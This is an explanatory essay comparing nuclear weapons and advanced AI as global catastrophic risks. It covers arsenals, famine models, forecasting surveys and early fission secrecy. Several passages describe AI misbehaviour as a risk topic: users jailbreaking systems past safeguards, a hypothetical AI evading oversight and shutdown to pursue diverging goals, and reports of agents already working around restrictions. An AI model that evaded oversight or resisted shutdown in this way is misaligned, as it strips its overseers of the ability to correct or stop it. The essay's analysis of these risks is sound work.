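# Nuclear weapons and advanced AI as threats: governing a danger that exists and one that does not yet

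## What exists of each threat today

Nuclear weapons are explosives that draw their energy from atomic nuclei. Fission weapons split heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Hydrogen, or thermonuclear, weapons use a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and release far more energy. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks that would otherwise require human thought, and "advanced AI" means today's most capable general-purpose systems and their near successors. Researchers class both nuclear weapons and advanced AI as global catastrophic risks, which could kill a large share of humanity, wreck civilisation worldwide or, in the extreme case, cause human extinction. In 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

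States have built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, set off more than 2,000 in tests and dropped two on cities. The gravest warnings about AI concern superintelligence, which would far surpass people at nearly all intellectual work and which nobody has built.

### The nuclear arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantling. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American.

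All these figures are estimates, because governments keep the exact numbers secret. Analysts work from observed forces, occasional disclosures and the amount of fissile material each state has probably produced. Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that every nuclear bomb needs. The evidence is much better for some states than for others. The American figure builds on an official count of 3,748 stockpiled warheads in September 2023, whereas Israel does not acknowledge having any.

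The table's 2026 estimates come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that is kept up to date. The information on launch authority in all nine states comes from *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019).

| State | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads | Who can order use (as of 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | President |
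| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | President |
| China | 620 | 620 | Central Military Commission, under the president |
| France | 290 | 370 | President |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Prime minister |
| India | 190 | 190 | Political council under the prime minister |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Committee of the National Command Authority |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Prime minister |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Supreme leader |

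The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the fall since then came in the 1990s. The total is still declining slightly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The estimate of usable warheads rose by roughly 130 in the year to January 2026. Part of that rise comes from a revised estimate for Russia and part from new weapons, above all in China. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) identifies China as the state expanding its arsenal fastest.

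Legal authority to order a nuclear strike differs from the physical ability to carry one out. Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the US president can order a launch without consulting anyone, including Congress. Officers must then authenticate and execute the order, and nearly every nuclear state claims to require two people at certain steps so that no officer can fire a weapon alone. Lewis and Tertrais trace these arrangements to what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when the leader orders their use and never otherwise, but rules that serve one aim tend to weaken the other.

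The demand for speed comes from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help it. A missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the continental United States, which leaves a president a few minutes to decide whether to launch a response before it lands. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so it can wait. Dumbacher reports that American forces have this capability, yet the United States also keeps the option to launch on warning, which carries some risk of responding to a false alarm.

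### How nuclear weapons kill

The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb with 21. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review that the US Congress requested, puts the immediate deaths in the two cities at 100,000 to 200,000 in total, a disputed figure. Others died later from radiation. Most strategic warheads today have yields above 100 kilotons.

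A nuclear explosion releases heat, a shock wave and radiation. The heat arrives first and can burn people and ignite materials kilometres away. The shock wave then knocks down buildings and starts more fires in the wreckage, though it can also blow out some flames. Where enough fuel lies close together, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single blaze with a powerful rising column of hot air. Radiation sickens or kills people near the explosion and raises survivors' risk of leukaemia and other cancers for decades. If the bomb explodes at or near the ground, it also pulverises buildings and carries the debris up into its cloud. Highly radioactive particles come down nearby within a day as fallout, while finer ones spread around the world.

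Little medical help would be available after a nuclear detonation in a populated area. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a meeting of scientists and policy specialists, saw no realistic way for a health system to respond to even one such detonation. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed or wounded many of the cities' doctors and nurses.

A large nuclear war might kill far more people through hunger than through the explosions. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall drops and harvests fail, including in countries that took no part in the war. Scientists call the severe form of this effect nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025)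 cites estimates of over 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. The calculation behind the higher estimate attributes 360 million deaths to the explosions themselves. It assumes no international trade in food and 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each. That is more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states now have deployed, and more than twice the 2,000 that the National Academies propose as a baseline for a major war.

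Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find that a great deal would, while those at the American weapons laboratories, including Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, predict less soot and milder cooling. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes much of the split to institutional interest, since a climate disaster that also harmed the attacker would weaken the case for striking first. That may explain why researchers hold different views, but it doesn't establish how a modern city would burn. The National Academies, which did no modelling of their own, found that the fuel in cities, the height of smoke plumes and the removal of soot by rain were all poorly understood. A United Nations scientific panel will report on the subject in 2027, according to *Panel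 on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that a nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction directly, though it would leave survivors much less able to deal with other threats.

### Advanced AI in December 2026

The most capable AI systems now work as agents. A user gives the system a goal in ordinary language, and it divides the goal into steps and carries them out with little supervision, writing and running programs and using websites and other tools. Businesses, governments and individuals use these systems widely. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make them, mostly as commercial products.

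The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, contrasts nuclear weapons, which governments developed and still control tightly, with AI, which private firms fund and steer. It puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, at under $50 billion, and investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. Much of that investment buys compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI.

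AI also has no unit as easy to count as the warhead. Each warhead contains fissile material that a state had to produce in large plants, whereas a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Chips and data centres are easier to count than models, but counting them would not show what the systems running on them can do.

Kristensen and Korda report that states already use AI in the systems that command their nuclear forces. Secrecy makes the extent hard to establish, but they assume AI is used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not launch decisions.

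Misuse is one of the two main routes by which people fear AI could cause a catastrophe. In this case, people turn AI to destructive ends and the system does what they ask. A government might use it to wage war with more force or speed. A small group trying to make a dangerous pathogen might use it to replace expertise they lacked. Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes "jailbreak" a system, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists report describes AI as open to abuse by a wider range of actors than nuclear technology. Misuse requires a system good enough to remove whatever obstacle now holds the attacker back, but it does not require superintelligence. Specialists disagree about how close present systems are to removing such obstacles.

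The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and can no longer be corrected or stopped. The argument is that developers could build a system that plans better than people do and acts on its own. Its goals would differ somewhat from the intended ones, because nobody knows how to specify or check such goals reliably. Being switched off or altered would get in the way of almost any goal, so the system would have a reason to evade oversight, and the ability to do so. It could then harm people on a vast scale without any hostility towards them, for instance by remaking the environment for some purpose to which human survival is irrelevant. Developers have already recorded agents working around restrictions, though with limited damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins identify loss of control as the AI scenario with the most direct link to extinction,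 but add that many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely. Sceptics can dispute that such a system is feasible, that its goals would diverge dangerously, or that people would fail to notice in time.

### Existence as a matter of degree

Nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not, but comparing attempts to control them requires a finer distinction. A weapon comes into existence in stages, and governments can try to intervene at any of them. The history of nuclear weapons includes attempts at every stage.

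| Stage | What exists | Nuclear weapons at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A concept, perhaps with calculations behind it | The physicist Leo Szilard conceives of a chain reaction, 1933 |
| Research programme | People and money committed to building the thing | The Manhattan Project, from 1942 |
| Tested prototype | A working example | The Trinity test in New Mexico, July 1945 |
| Deployed weapon | Working examples in the hands of those who would use them | The bombs for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 |
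| Large arsenal | Great numbers, with forces, factories and doctrines built around them | About 70,300 warheads, 1986 |

Nuclear weapons have been deployed since the Cold War. AI agents are in mass use in 2026, so the danger of misuse comes at least partly from systems already deployed. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and spending very large sums on the research, but none has a working example.

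Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial in the journal of the Arms Control Association, treats AI as "a present reality" and cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they may be close to automating AI research. If AI systems can soon improve AI, today's agents look like early prototypes of superintelligence, which may follow soon after. Those who think superintelligence requires a discovery nobody has yet made will see today's agents as a different kind of thing, and may doubt that research aimed at superintelligence can reach its goal at all. The Trinity test settled in one morning whether an atomic bomb would work, but AI abilities grow unevenly, and there is no agreed test for when a system becomes too capable to control.

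The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* likens AI to the slow, branching disruptions of a nuclear winter and rejects the picture of a single future event. It points to disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media as harms already under way. These harms are evidence that AI can damage societies, but only weak evidence about loss of control, because a flood of false images does not depend on any system escaping correction. It therefore makes sense to place deployed AI and superintelligence separately on the scale, though the distance between them is disputed.

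### The question of timing

Arms control is agreement between states to limit, ban or inspect weapons. It usually depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties comply. New START, which expired in February 2026, was the last remaining treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each side to deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads, and each side's inspectors visited the other's sites until that arrangement broke down. These inspections were possible because the missiles already existed. Ex ante regulation, meaning rules made before a weapon exists or is widely used, often has nothing comparable to inspect.

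The best-known form of the general problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People cannot foresee a technology's social effects early in its life, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the harmful effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and costly.

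A weapon that does not yet exist is easier to govern in some ways and harder in others. No army has trained to use it, no factories or jobs depend on it, and no state would have to give it up. But it also has no victims and no settled design, so negotiators may not know what to prohibit, and a government that fears falling behind can dismiss the danger as speculative. On balance, does non-existence make a threat easier or harder to govern?

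Past attempts at control can help answer this question because they came at different stages. If early action has the advantage, agreements made before deployment should be more common or last longer than those made after it. If the lack of evidence matters more, early attempts should fail because governments could not agree on what the danger was. But a ban that holds is only weak evidence for early action when no state badly wanted the weapon.

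## How likely each catastrophe is, and how anyone can know

Nobody can estimate the risk of either catastrophe by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires, because no war has involved nuclear attacks by both sides and nobody has lost control of a superintelligence. For nuclear war, analysts do have 81 years of experience with the weapons, a record of false alarms and physical models of the aftermath. For superintelligence, they have observations of weaker systems and arguments about what a stronger one would do.

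### Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. If an event has happened in s out of n trials, the rule puts its probability in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without nuclear use in war give an annual chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%.

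The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual probability p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). That gives 1/82 for 81 quiet years and 1/182 for 181. Dividing 1/182 by 1/82 gives the chance that another hundred quiet years will follow the first 81, which is about 45%. That leaves about a 55% chance of at least one nuclear use in the next hundred years. Fixing the annual risk at 1/83 for the whole century would give about 70%. Laplace's figure is lower because each further quiet year would be evidence that the risk was small.

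These numbers cover any use in war, including a single small weapon fired at a ship. They also depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Using another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities, halves the annual figure to 0.6%. Counting 1945 as a year with an event instead doubles it to 2.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* describes the same problem among participants in a large 2022 forecasting tournament. Some took the past rate of hostile use to be one or two events in 77 years, while others treated the Second World War as an exception and took the rate to be zero. One team noted that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

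The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year. Two states had nuclear weapons in 1950 and nine have them now, and arsenals have grown and shrunk since then, so the absence of nuclear attacks in the 1990s may be a poor guide to the risk in the 2030s. The record also suffers from survivorship bias, because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count the years. Anyone able to count them will find no such war in their past, however high the risk was. This matters less for a limited nuclear attack, which would leave many witnesses. The 81 years are therefore fair evidence that nuclear use is rare, but weaker evidence about how likely the worst wars are.

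### Near misses

Laplace's rule gives a year that nearly ended in nuclear war the same weight as a calm one. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. On 27 October American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to crew members' later accounts, the captain had lost contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun. He ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing.

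On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the false alarm could have led to war only if his superiors had believed it and acted on it.

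Some participants in the 2022 tournament tried to build a forecast from such incidents by listing them and giving each a probability of ending in war. The result depends almost entirely on the probabilities chosen. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 10% chance of war, the chance of at least one war would have been 65%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been under 10%. Nobody can rerun 1983 to find out which probability is closer to the truth, and governments may still be keeping other incidents secret. The same incidents can also support opposite conclusions, since a false alarm that led to nothing shows that the warning system failed but also that the people operating it handled the failure correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who gave these incidents more weight tended to put the risk higher.

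### From explosions to famine

Whether a nuclear war became a global catastrophe would depend largely on famine. The estimate of more than 5 billion deaths after a war between Russia and the United States comes from a chain of computer models published in 2022. A climate model calculated how much sunlight, warmth and rain would be lost in the years after a given quantity of soot entered the stratosphere. A crop model used those results to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and a fishery model estimated the catch at sea. The researchers then worked out how many people each country could keep alive on 1,911 kilocalories a day if everyone else there received nothing. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) gives the range of results as 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food two years after the war. Four of the scenarios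 show how the toll rises with the amount of soot.

| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Explosions | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
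| 150 | Russia, the United States and its allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

All four death tolls are based on the assumptions that countries stop trading food and use up their stores within a year, that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses. In the same models, 47 million tonnes of soot would still leave enough food for everyone on Earth if people instead ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world. With 150 million tonnes, crops would supply about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war, and sharing alone could not make up the loss.

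Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, modelled the case of 150 million tonnes of soot with and without food trade, and concluded that fast adaptation and continued trade could prevent many, potentially all, of the deaths. But in the network model in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, a severe loss of sunlight cuts food imports by 50 to 100% in many countries. The least predictable part of the calculation is probably how governments would treat one another's hungry populations just after a nuclear war.

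The dispute over how much soot would reach the stratosphere is only one source of doubt. The National Academies point out that each step from explosion to famine adds uncertainty. They also criticise studies that assume a state would fire its whole arsenal, and think it more likely that a state would fire about half.

Even the worst scenario falls well short of extinction, leaving about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the calculation with food. Australia and New Zealand fare much better than most countries. Tournament participants who doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone argued that a war between great powers would mainly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) describes nuclear winter as unlikely to end farming altogether. Ozone loss would also cause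 deaths from skin cancer, more than 75,000 in some scenarios, but far fewer than the famine would cause.

### Why nobody can make such a count for superintelligence

With no trials and no events, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or one half. That number comes entirely from the starting assumption and contains no information about AI. The years before superintelligence don't count as trials either. Nobody had built superintelligence in 2025, so there would have been no superintelligence catastrophe that year whether it would be safe or lethal, and the absence of one is not evidence for either.

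Some people estimate the risk from superintelligence by comparing it to past cases. New technologies in general have never come close to killing everyone, which suggests a very low risk, but species that met a much more capable competitor often did badly, which suggests a high one. No evidence settles which of these groups superintelligence belongs to.

Incidents with existing AI agents are the closest thing AI has to near misses. They show that developers do not fully control their systems, but people could still shut those systems down, so the incidents cannot show how a more capable system would behave or whether anyone could stop it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. People in the industry still share guesses, which they call "p(doom)", but some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others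 include the collapse of civilisation.

### What forecasters estimated in 2020 and 2022

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which people never recover. The figures are his own rough judgements after surveying the arguments.

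In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 people answered similar questions. Eighty were experts in relevant fields, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Between June and October they made individual forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' answers. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors. The AI results come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

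| Estimate | Outcome | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 0.1% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| XPT specialists in each field, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |

The nuclear specialists gave an 8% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, twice the superforecasters' figure. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for catastrophe implies that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The difference makes sense if the AI has goals of its own. A nuclear war stops when the weapons run out, even if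 people on remote islands are still alive, whereas an AI acting against humanity could keep going.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, and that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The samples also had problems. Only 13 nuclear specialists answered the nuclear questions. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives AI risk high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

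The same discussion describes a separate survey of the public in which people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect is probably weaker among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to small probabilities, but nobody had measured it. Other skilled forecasters also reached very different numbers. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe of any kind happened before AI became advanced enough to plan strategically.

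The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists 24.6%.

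This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust their view of what it would do. A forecaster who is wrong about mathematics contests can still be right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

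### Newer estimates

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of nuclear specialists, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.25% and 0.05% a year, well below the 1.2% a year from Laplace's rule, though that figure also covers much smaller attacks. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it.

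Earlier surveys give reason not to read such numbers too precisely. In 2005 the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but a single decade without an attack is only weak evidence against a 20% forecast. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports a pilot study that uses the extent of disagreement among skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists as a rough indication of the uncertainty.

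For AI, the most informative recent source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and respondents gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

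| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Much of the disagreement about AI risk is therefore about how capable AI will become, which will be easier to check over the next few years than the odds of extinction.

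Other surveys produce more frightening numbers partly because they cover milder events. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. According to MIT Sloan, a catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths is far below a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people, and so is the threshold of 10 million deaths in the survey of nuclear experts. The nuclear experts' 5% therefore can't be compared with the AI panel's 10% to decide which danger is greater.

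### Whether speculative risks should weigh less than demonstrated ones

Some critics would give survey estimates of extinction risk from AI little weight in policy, however carefully they were collected. Nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities and warning systems have falsely reported attacks, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that attention to speculative scenarios draws research and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A more general worry is that anyone can invent a catastrophe that has no track record, and a government that took every one seriously would have no money left for known dangers.

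Sceptics of AI extinction add that the argument for it has many steps. In a five-step version, superintelligence has to be possible, someone has to build it, its goals have to diverge dangerously from the intended ones, people have to fail to correct it, and it has to be able to kill everyone. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely each step is judged to be, and there is little data on most of them. Some participants in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before deaths reached 10% of humanity.

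The main reply is that a missing track record is not evidence of safety. The atomic bomb had no track record before July 1945, and the physicists who trusted their calculations were right. Worried researchers also have some evidence, since developers have already seen AI agents evade restrictions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in a 2023 survey, the median estimate among AI researchers for the chance of something like human extinction was about 5%, and that several wordings of the question got similar answers. Researchers could agree and still be wrong, but their agreement distinguishes this fear from an arbitrary story.

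The lack of a historical record is not evidence of danger either. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and others calculated that it could not. That danger was as speculative as superintelligence is now, but physicists could settle the question with well-tested theory. There is no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. It therefore seems reasonable to treat estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI as tentative and revise them quickly as evidence arrives, but not to assume the risk is zero.

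Each threat includes both demonstrated and speculative risks. Nuclear explosions have happened, but a nuclear winter that kills billions is a prediction from models that nobody has tested at full scale. Deployed AI has already caused harm, but loss of control over superintelligence is also a prediction. A policy that counted only demonstrated harm would ignore much of what makes nuclear war a global catastrophic risk.

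Deciding where to direct effort also requires estimating how much it would reduce the danger. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six feasible policies, including a secure crisis network between leaders and reviews of safeguards against accidental use, would together halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI much lower odds of causing extinction than the specialists did, but both groups made it a priority for additional resources.

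## The fission bomb, 1939–1946: control attempted before and just after the first test

Scientists began trying to control nuclear weapons before anyone knew whether the weapons would work. Between 1939 and 1946, they and a few officials first tried to keep the research secret. They then tried to bring the Soviet Union into an agreement while American laboratories were still building the bomb, and finally to put the dangerous parts of the industry under international ownership. These efforts did not prevent an arms race, but the obstacles to control changed as the bomb went from a possibility to a working weapon.

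### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Fission releases neutrons as well as energy, and if enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, a chain reaction follows. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission. He applied for a patent in 1934 and in 1936 gave it to the British Admiralty, which could keep it secret.

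For five years the idea of a nuclear chain reaction needed little guarding. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) names only one other person who had it in that time, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission. After the news spread in January, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. Szilard, by now in New York, wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him.

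Fermi disliked secrecy but eventually gave way. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late because the American press already knew of related experiments. Ord adds that Fermi and Joliot-Curie both wanted to publish their hard-won discoveries. Others objected on principle, above all the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who thought science should stay open and rise above national disputes. The Paris group published in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and their second article showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed.

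Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Fermi had found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a method of making what we now call plutonium. Szilard saw that chemists could separate plutonium from uranium far more cheaply than they could separate uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the rest, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

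The effect of these silences is hard to judge. Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. An American team also published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The secrecy itself alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that prominent names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

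Katja Grace examined Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and acted successfully to reduce the risk. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that his predictions were good, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military. She could not establish which of the two he had intended. His later efforts led physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie refused to do so, which largely ended the campaign and set off weapons programmes in several countries. Grace judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

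Szilard also helped to start the American programme. He feared a German bomb, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn that such a weapon was feasible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million in the next three years and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after that. Spending rose after British scientists calculated that a bomb was practical and one of them, Mark Oliphant, flew to the United States to find out why the Americans had not responded.

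Officials had some excuse for their slowness. In 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 with a shell to reflect neutrons back, which made the idea look absurd. It came to look urgent early in 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, put the amount at a pound or two. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium.

Fear of Germany made restraint harder still. Frisch later explained that he continued the work because some German scientist had very probably had the same idea. That was a sensible guess in 1940, but the German programme never came close to a bomb. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known this.

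### What spies did to the American lead

The Manhattan Project hid its work well from the American public but poorly from the Soviet Union. Ord cites an estimate that Soviet spies sent home 10,000 typewritten pages. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of Britain's bomb research at about the time American scientists first saw it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied detailed designs for the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists had believed that a reactor needed enriched uranium, but in 1943 they learned through espionage that it would run on natural uranium and also produce plutonium.

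Ord reports that this probably saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the United States' lead over the Soviet Union from four years to five or six, which would have been useful but would hardly have controlled the weapon.

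Ord also sees the episode as a warning about AI. Important ideas leaked from the British and American programmes within roughly two months to two years. If AI laboratories leak at a similar rate, a leading developer could not build very powerful systems first and make them safe afterwards, because its rivals would be close behind. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual help from communist sympathisers. But theft could also matter more for AI than it did for the bomb. Soviet engineers with stolen designs still had to build reactors and factories, whereas anyone who copied a trained model would need only the compute to run it.

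### Bohr, Churchill and the Franck Report

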